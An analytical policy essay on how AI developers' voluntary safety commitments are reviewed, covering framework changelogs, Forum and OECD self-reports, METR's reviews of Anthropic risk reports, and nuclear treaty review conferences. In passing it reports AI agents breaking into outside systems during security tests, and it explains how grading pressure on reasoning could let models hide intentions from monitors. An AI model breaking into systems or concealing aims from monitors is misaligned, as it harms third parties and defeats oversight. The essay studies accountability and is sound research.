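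It is harder to say whether Anthropic was learning or retreating when it removed the pause commitment. The ambiguous results of its biology tests were new evidence and a good reason to doubt that any single test result should trigger a pause. But METR had already discussed the argument about less careful rivals when it first proposed such policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, and Anthropic made its promise anyway.

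The timing also suggests retreat. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher danger lines within two years, so the promise was about to become harder to keep. Downs and colleagues would expect a company to give up a deep promise at that point if nobody could penalise it. Karnofsky responds that changing the policy early and openly was better than abandoning it at the last moment. That is a good argument for announcing the change when Anthropic did, but it doesn't make the new promise as strong as the old one.

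Anthropic has promised that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A good result would show that it had kept the promises in the current version, but not whether it had also kept those in the 2023 version.

### What California and the European Union require

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they materially modify a framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. According to Zhu, the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

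A company can meet these duties without listing every change, because a justification only has to explain why it revised the framework. Halden could write that it had "revised our framework to reflect lessons from recent testing". That might be the true reason for all 20 of its changes, but a reader would not learn what they were. The European duty to explain how the framework changed is more demanding, but Zhu thinks a company could still meet it by describing changes in groups. Halden might add that it had "updated our thresholds and reporting procedures", and the reader would still not know that it had stopped reporting dangerous results to the government.

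California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has not yet made companies' accounts noticeably more complete. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent for the five after it. With so few revisions, the increase could easily be due to chance.

xAI may be the first real test of the duty to justify changes. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's law. Six months later it made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no published explanation. That does not establish a violation. The law does not define "material modification", and Zhu counted changes to individual commitments, whereas the law refers to the framework as a whole. But California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could reasonably ask xAI where its justification is.

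Companies can also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a document that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, separate from its voluntary policy. If California treats only that document as the company's framework, Anthropic could weaken the voluntary policy, which contained the pause commitment, without having to justify the change to anyone. The compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company could check the changelog against them.

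Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would be easier to produce, since software can generate one automatically, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions in full. Of its 15 marked passages, six were editorial and the other nine amounted to five material changes. For two of those five, Anthropic had not stated anywhere whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment. A short list published with the redline would have given readers that information. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the code, so it could compile such lists itself without a new law.

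## Self-reports through the Frontier Model Forum and the OECD

Even a complete changelog records only what a company promised, so outsiders often depend on the company's own account to learn what it did. Leading AI developers give such accounts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and through a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. A company knows more about its conduct than any outside scorer, so a candid self-report could reveal failures that no scorecard would find, but the company also has the most to lose by revealing them.

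### What the Forum publishes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a member must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. These six companies also got the highest scores on the White House commitments.

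The Forum is a nonprofit that describes itself as "industry-supported". Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, but the annual report does not show how much came from each company. The board has six members, one from each company, and most of them work on policy or public affairs. A board member who criticised a company's record would therefore be criticising their own employer or a fellow member's.

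The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The mandates do not include checking whether members keep their promises.

Most of the annual report lists work the Forum has produced or paid for. The list includes nine short briefs and four longer technical reports, on subjects such as biological risk thresholds and third-party assessments, as well as grants from the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropists financed. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and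 academics can use the test.

The annual report does not count the items that members have shared with one another, give results for individual members or list any missed commitments. All six members met the Paris summit deadline for publishing a safety framework. The report does not mention this, although it names all ten panellists from the event about frameworks that the Forum held at the summit. The Forum requires members to have a track record of safety, but the report does not state whether anyone checks that existing members still have one.

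In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members "have successfully shared the covered information", including collections of jailbreaks. It said that this had helped companies make their models safer, and that the Forum had used the agreement to write guidance on biology and hacking requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work.

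The update contains no numbers either, so readers can't tell whether six companies each shared hundreds of jailbreaks or two shared a handful while the other four only read them. The Forum could publish how many items each member contributed in a year without describing any of them. A member could inflate its total with trivial items, so the number of items that led another company to fix something would be more useful.

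### Confidential sharing and incident reporting

The Frontier Model Forum explained its approach in a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief argues that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting, and that a system designed for one will do the other badly.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting |
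|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, often before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets a set definition |
| Who tells whom | Companies tell each other, and sometimes exchange information with governments and researchers | A company tells an authority |
| Why they do it | Usually by voluntary agreement | Usually because a law, regulation or order requires it |
| What it is for | Learning and prevention | Oversight |

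Suppose a tester at Halden, the invented developer, finds that a model will explain a dangerous laboratory procedure if the user splits the request across several conversations. Halden could warn the other Forum members that day, before anyone has misused the flaw, and they could test their own models for it. If someone later used the flaw to get working instructions, Halden might have to report the incident to a government.

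The Forum has good reasons for keeping the contents of such warnings confidential. A published jailbreak would help attackers until every affected company had fixed the flaw. Companies would also share less if they expected a regulator to penalise them, a rival to exploit the information or someone to sue. The agreement therefore allows recipients to use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards. The Forum also argues that sharing a warning should not in itself create a duty to report it to a government, because companies would keep quiet about near misses if it did.

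None of these reasons would prevent the Forum from publishing totals. The brief claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but describes none of them, though a company could presumably describe a flaw once everyone had fixed it.

The Forum treats sharing and reporting as complementary, and recent events show why sharing alone would not be enough. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies the agents broke into. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The Forum's agreement covers offensive hacking and models that act on their own, so members could discuss such an incident in detail without anyone else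 learning of it.

The Forum wants governments to define reportable incidents precisely, with advice from the companies that will have to report them. Precise definitions would help, since vague ones lead companies to report different things. But the companies giving the advice would benefit from a narrow definition.

### Is the Forum a review forum?

The Forum was never given the job of exposing its members' broken promises, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not doing so. Trade associations sometimes set safety duties for their members, as the chemical industry's did with its Responsible Care programme. The Forum has set none, and if it began to police its members, they might stop telling each other about their mistakes.

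But companies also get credit for belonging to the Forum. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House promises, they counted membership as evidence of sharing information. Outsiders therefore need to know whether members share anything after they join, and the Forum's publications don't contain enough information to tell. This is a fair criticism even though the Forum was never meant to police anyone, and the Forum could answer it by publishing a single page of figures.

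### How the Hiroshima reports work

In 2023 the G7 governments adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct, which recommends 11 actions to AI developers. They then asked the OECD for something closer to a review, with ways to monitor whether companies were voluntarily following the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes about those systems, who is in charge when something goes wrong, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it supports and how its work benefits society. Most questions were open-ended, and there was no page limit.

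Under the OECD's original rules, an organisation that chose to take part had to answer every question, attest that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge and report again within 12 months. OECD staff checked that the organisation was based in an eligible country, had left no question blank and had provided working links, but they did not check whether the answers were true. The OECD then published each report in full under the organisation's name.

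The rules allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from its public list of participants if the organisation reported late, gave inaccurate information or "acted in a manner that is not in line with its submission". A company that valued its place on the list would have some reason to be honest. But the OECD did not verify the reports, so someone else would usually have to discover that one was false.

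### Who reported again

In spring 2025, the OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations named in its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. More reports followed slowly until 28 May 2026, when the OECD replaced the questionnaire with version 2.0 and the count of reports started again.

| Date | Reports |
|---|---|
| First publication, spring 2025 | 19 |
| End of May 2025 | 20 |
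| Late November 2025 | 24 |
| End of December 2025 to May 2026 | 25 |
| Version 2.0, by 2 October 2026 | 31 |
| Version 2.0, by 19 November 2026 | 35 |

The first round fits well with the idea that deadlines prompt reports. The deadline was in mid-April 2025, and 12 of the first 19 reports are dated 11 to 18 April. One more followed in May, and then there were none until October.

The OECD's full list shows that 16 of the 25 first-round organisations had reported again by 19 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nine that had not were ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education business. AI21 Labs had tripled its transparency score in 2024, so a company can respond well to one review and drop out of another.

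All nine had gone more than a year without reporting, though ABEJA, Amazon and Milestone were at most five weeks over. Fourteen of the 16 that reported again had also taken more than a year. The OECD is probably mostly to blame for that, because it was still revising the questionnaire when their second reports fell due. It was also inconsistent, since the original rules required an annual report but its 2025 announcement only encouraged one.

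At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) published the names of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. It encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. By 19 November, about 20 of those that had pledged had reported, but others, including Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank, had not. They have not broken the pledge, because it had no deadline, and the OECD has since moved the cut-off for its analysis to 15 January 2027. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported without being on the list of pledges.

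The total has grown mostly because of organisations that do not develop the most capable models. Of the 19 newcomers under version 2.0, only Cohere is among the twenty companies whose safety frameworks METR tracks. The other newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Ten of the 19 are French, whereas no French organisation reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and Japan, which began the process, had supplied nine of the 25 first-round reports. Governments therefore seem better at recruiting companies at home than abroad. Meta and xAI have not reported in either round.

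### What the reports contain

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). A summary of their findings, OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, reports that red-teaming was widespread. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and used more advanced methods to test for them. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical labels such as watermarks. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts.

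When the OECD (2025) announced the analysis, it said that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The analysis could establish only that developers had reported taking such steps.

Some answers in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) are much more specific than others. Asked how it tests its models, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had examined GPT-4o before release, which an outsider could try to check. Asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks, it answered only "yes".

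OpenAI submitted this report in April 2025, the same month it revised its safety framework. Zhu found that OpenAI had failed to mention about a quarter of the material changes in that revision. The questionnaire covered how OpenAI classified risks, and the company could answer accurately by describing its current policy, without explaining what the policy used to require.

A more critical study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), came from researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the questionnaire's designers, members of civil society groups, and staff at major developers and companies that use AI.

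The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, and Anthropic's was 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find details of a model in one report and only company-wide practices in the other. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, which they could later change or delete.

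Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates. Suppose Halden writes that it "has a process for reviewing high-risk releases". Readers can't tell from this whether the process stopped two releases last year, has never stopped one, or is only due to start in the spring.

Some developers of the largest models were among the vaguest, even though they had the staff to write detailed answers. They relied on documents they had already published and said little about how their policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may manage what they disclose more carefully. If so, more attention to the reports might make them less informative, at least while nobody checks the answers.

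The survey by Bogen and colleagues is weaker evidence than their reading of the reports. The 110 respondents found it through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack groups, so they are not a representative sample. About half knew of the questionnaire but not in detail, and awareness is probably lower among people who do not follow AI policy. According to their published list of questions, Bogen and colleagues also asked organisations that had reported whether doing so had encouraged changes to their internal policies. That question is very close to the test of added effect, but the study does not give the number who answered yes, no or maybe.

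Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers later took a policy job at Amazon's cloud business. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings, which do include criticism of large developers that a donor would not have asked for.

### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 addresses some of these problems. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a written explanation, which makes it possible to count how many organisations report a practice. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI can each focus on the questions relevant to them. The OECD also simplified the questionnaire for small businesses and added questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

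The new format has already produced more precise results. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, covers the 31 organisations that reported between June and September. Twenty-six of them build or use agents. Of these, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks that agents pose and six did not, a gap that would have been much harder to find with the old questionnaire. Only eight of the 26 described assessments of the whole system in which an agent works, including the tools and data it can reach.

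Ticking a box is also easier than writing a paragraph. One box in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is for "incident reports, including reports shared by other organizations". Halden could tick it if one employee had read one such report. The American nursing home inspectors whom Braithwaite and colleagues studied ticked "met" beside standards they had not read. Those inspectors worked for the government, whereas organisations using the OECD framework tick the boxes about themselves, and the OECD still does not verify their answers.

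### Signs of ritualism

OECD staff read the reports, publish analyses of them and have used the feedback to improve the questionnaire. But their analyses mostly cover the participants as a group. In the article on agents, they quote a good answer from a very small business without naming it, even though its report is public. If they are reluctant to name a company even for a good answer, they are unlikely to challenge one publicly.

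Neither the Forum's annual report nor the OECD's summary of the first round names a company that had failed to keep a promise, although Google had published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google submitted its first report to the OECD on 18 April 2025, only days after publishing the card. The Hiroshima code encourages developers to report publicly on their systems, so the OECD could reasonably have asked Google about the delay.

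Both channels have also restated old promises. When the Forum began, it accepted a mandate to set up ways of sharing information among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". In May 2026, almost three years later, its information-sharing agreement still covered only the six members, and it planned to "explore" sharing with governments. The Forum acknowledged this and called the agreement a first step, but it gave no date for the next one.

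The original rules already required organisations that had reported in 2025 to report again within a year. When some of these organisations pledged to complete version 2.0, they repeated that duty without its deadline. ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank all made the pledge, and none had reported again by 19 November 2026.

These signs mean different things for the two bodies. The Forum exists to help its members share information and improve their methods. It may be doing that well, though its publications provide little evidence either way. The Hiroshima reports are easier to criticise because the G7 wanted to monitor whether companies were following its code, and a company can complete the whole procedure without anyone finding out whether it does.

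### What participants gained

Companies that took part nevertheless reported benefits that outsiders would not see. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews by University of Tokyo researchers with 11 of the first 19 organisations. Many said that preparing the report had been as valuable as publishing it, because different departments had to agree on terms and decide who was responsible for what. The OECD's own analysis found that the work had improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. For example, a company might discover that its lawyers and engineers each thought the other team was handling incident reports, and fix the problem before anyone outside knew about it.

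This evidence comes from organisations that had volunteered to report and had some reason to say it was worthwhile. But the benefit is plausible, and both it and the Forum's claim that shared warnings led to safer models fit the managerial theory of Chayes and Chayes. Better coordination may help a company keep its promises, though no participant identified a broken promise that a company repaired because of its report.

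Participants were much less willing to be compared. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system in June 2025, several objected strongly. They feared that simple rankings would discourage organisations from taking part and encourage them to tailor their answers to the scoring. According to the OECD's summary, rankings could also penalise honesty. This is a serious objection, because a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides the same weakness behind a vague answer. But without scoring or checking, companies can still give vague answers without penalty.

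Bogen and colleagues suggest a remedy that would not require a ranking. Companies could state which parts of their reports an independent auditor had examined, when, and what the auditor found. They could also separate measures already in use from those only planned. A company could still make false statements, but readers would know which of its statements an auditor had checked.

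## Company risk reports checked by outside reviewers

Anthropic already does part of what Bogen and colleagues recommended. When it gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, the company promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it believes its models are and why. The first report came out that month and the second in mid-August. METR, the nonprofit that tracks safety frameworks, has reviewed sections of both, with access to unpublished material. METR had also reviewed a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described that report as practice for possible future duties under the company's policy. These reviews cover about a year, which is long enough to check whether Anthropic fixed the faults METR found.

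### What METR concluded in October 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The company rated the risk as low. It had rated it very low in February, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

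Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk.

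A model that fails at long, complicated tasks probably can't cause a catastrophe, even if its developer has badly misjudged its aims. But this becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, and Anthropic will then have to rely on the evidence about safeguards and training that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A public version can give too favorable an impression even if everything in it is true. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, correctly reports that its monitors caught 95 of 100 planted violations. Only the private version describes the five they missed, which any engineer would have spotted at a glance. People who read just the public version wouldn't know that the monitors miss easy cases.

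The review was "relatively lightweight", and Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had written all the evidence, so the review was not verification in the strict sense. METR could see where the internal version was less reassuring than the public one, but it had no way to find a problem that Anthropic had left out of both.

### What changed when METR asked questions

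A year earlier, METR had made more effort to check Anthropic's statements. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave the company a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it answers. A model rewarded or punished for its notes might learn to keep bad intentions out of them, and monitors that read the notes would then miss those intentions.

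Anthropic first said that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report before publishing it. A scorecard based on public documents could not have led Anthropic to make this correction, because its first answer was never public.

To check whether the company's answers were honest, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. That volunteer's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's, but one interview is a very weak check on an organisation of that size.

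An early draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant criticisms. The final version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had changed the report in response, though some of the remaining criticisms were new. METR and Anthropic published the review and the report on the same day. In 2026, however, the reviews came out more than two months after the reports, so early readers didn't have METR's criticisms.

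Preparing for a reviewer can also expose a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is better evidence that a review made a difference than most reviews can offer, because Anthropic itself traced the discovery to the work of sharing transcripts with METR, though this is still the company's own account.

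### Whether later reports fixed the faults

METR's earlier criticisms and recommendations can be compared with what Anthropic later did.

| METR's criticism or recommendation | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025: avoid training pressure on models' written reasoning | Anthropic disclosed in August that grading had reached models' reasoning |
| October 2025: test the monitors against known incidents or deliberately flawed models | The August report contains evaluations of the monitors, but METR thought the monitoring weaker than it looked in public |
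| October 2025: document incidents better and share them with reviewers | Anthropic disclosed several of its own mistakes and gathered transcripts for METR |
| May 2026: consider the danger of AI speeding up research before it fully automates it | The August report estimates the speed-up |
| May 2026: use better evidence than a small staff survey | Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores and internal training metrics, most of which readers cannot see |

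Anthropic acted on most of these points, at least in part, and became more open about its errors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists disclosures from the August report, including that agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. In his heading for the first item in the table, he writes that the company had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot". METR had warned about that problem ten months earlier, so the review evidently did not prevent it, though it led to better disclosure.

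The two May criticisms concern the February report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI takes over research and development and makes it dangerously fast. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and crude to show much. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

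In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR took Anthropic's planned changes to the section into account but still thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both versions of the review with an appendix on how they differed, and did the same for a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see which criticisms disappeared after Anthropic revised its text. They can learn much less from most companies' changelogs for their safety frameworks.

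By August the argument had shifted to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

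METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk had been low, but said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research between the two reports, so the two verdicts aren't directly comparable.

METR has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in every round, but its agreement has become less reassuring over time. In 2025 METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by the models was very low. In October 2026 it agreed only that the risk from misalignment was low, and it had more serious doubts about the evidence. These reviews involve only one reviewer and one company, and the models changed between rounds, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reviews from what Anthropic would have learned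 anyway.

### What a reviewer may publish

According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusion. Anthropic had more say in the wording of a summary of METR's tests on another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

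METR deserves credit for disclosing the company's unused veto, since readers couldn't judge it otherwise. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block a report may write more gently from the start, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

Anthropic has since accepted stricter terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published five days before the October review, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what the researchers publish. It can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction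 is justified.

A large assessment that METR published in November shows why redactions may matter more than vetoes. METR began the work in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

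Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and for a company worried about a race, it is about safety as well as business. But when reviewers get more access to details that are then redacted, their verdict can be better informed yet harder for the public to check. How much the public can check will depend largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture".

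### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. In its October announcement, Anthropic said it wants evaluators to be experts who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR does this work unpaid, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is far too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Ten million dollars of its recent funding came through a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and co-wrote the 2025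 trial report.

Gyges also objected to Anthropic's comparison with the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, but Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The objections about power and size are hard to answer. The objection about closeness is weaker than it was when Gyges wrote in September, because METR has since published two reviews that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. But both endorsed the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell whether a more distant reviewer with the same access would have done the same. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. If two unconnected evaluators examined the same section separately, their disagreements would be informative.

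### Auditing without a standard

Auditing firms have raised similar questions about the White House accord, whose signatories are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by commissioning a thorough examination or by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships, defined criteria and independent checks on their work.

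Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so rules that favour accredited assessors would bring it business. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose summary mentions protecting careful auditors from being "undercut" by careless ones. Anyone can confirm the gap they describe by reading the accord's two pages, but their commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the remedy they propose. Desai accepts that conventional auditors do not automatically understand how models behave, just as technical evaluators may know little about auditing a company's governance.

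METR's reviews have a clear method but no outside standard. In 2025 METR called a problem "significant" if it made a claim meaningfully more uncertain, and "critical" if it was likely to affect the report's key conclusion. These ratings measure how well a company has supported its own argument, so Halden could get a better review by claiming less, such as by rating a risk "moderate" on the same evidence that failed to support "low". With a fixed standard, such as a minimum share of planted violations that monitors must catch, the reviewer could fail the company for falling short.

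### Reviews at other companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models itself and wrote a private report for each company, as described in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies decided which unpublished evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over that report. Because METR did its own tests, it relied less on the companies' arguments than it did when reviewing Anthropic's reports. One round can't show whether any of the four companies fixed the problems METR found.

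In a pilot exercise, METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

All four companies agreed to METR's review, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to agree. xAI, which did not explain any of its framework revisions, was not one of the four. Its owner, SpaceX, has now promised to hire an auditor under the accord, but it can choose which one.

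## The record of nuclear treaty review conferences

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's reports for about a year, while governments have been reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975. The treaty's longer record lets us see what happens when the same promises are reviewed repeatedly.

The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and they promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for that commitment and access to peaceful nuclear technology.

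### How the review works

The treaty calls for a conference every five years but does not specify what the conference should produce (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026, *The False Binary*). Members have always tried to agree on a final document or declaration, which they can adopt only by consensus.

A conference usually lasts four weeks. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, three main committees divide the work, with one covering disarmament, another the spread of nuclear weapons and the third peaceful uses. The conference president, a diplomat from a member state, combines their drafts into a single document and tries to settle what the committees could not. Members can also submit national reports assessing how they themselves are carrying out the treaty.

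In 1995 the members made the review process more demanding. The treaty's initial 25-year term was ending, and they had to decide whether to extend it. Many states without nuclear weapons were reluctant to make it permanent without firmer promises of disarmament, so the members agreed on a package. *Strengthening the Review Process for the Treaty* (NPT Review and Extension Conference, 1995) provided for a ten-day preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a conference, to discuss the treaty's aims as well as procedure. Conferences would "look forward as well as back", judging the past five years and identifying where to make progress next. Another decision set goals for disarmament and non-proliferation, and a resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

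The package gave states without nuclear weapons more opportunities to ask about disarmament. But they also lost some bargaining power, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

| Conference | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Permanent extension, two other decisions and the Middle East resolution, but no agreed review of the previous five years | Disarmament |
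| 2000 | Full final document, including thirteen steps towards disarmament | None that prevented agreement |
| 2005 | Procedural report only | The status of the thirteen steps, and the agenda |
| 2010 | Agreed plan of 64 actions, with a separate review by the president | Members could not agree on the review |
| 2015 | Procedural report only | A proposed conference on the Middle East |
| 2022 | Procedural report and a working group on improving the review | Wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
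| 2026 | No agreed document on the treaty's substance | Wording about Iran, among other disputes |

### From thirteen steps to 64 actions

At the 2000 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, one of thirteen steps agreed there. Other steps included bringing the nuclear test-ban treaty into force, negotiating a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty two years later. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reports that the test-ban treaty is still not in force and that the body meant to negotiate the production ban remains deadlocked.

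By the 2005 conference, the American government no longer accepted the thirteen steps as a starting point. Another member blocked the draft agenda because it did not commit the conference to consider earlier outcomes. The members took until the tenth day to adopt an agenda and another week to divide time among the committees, which left nine days for everything else. Most states do not regard a final document as legally binding, so a new government can reject what its predecessor accepted.

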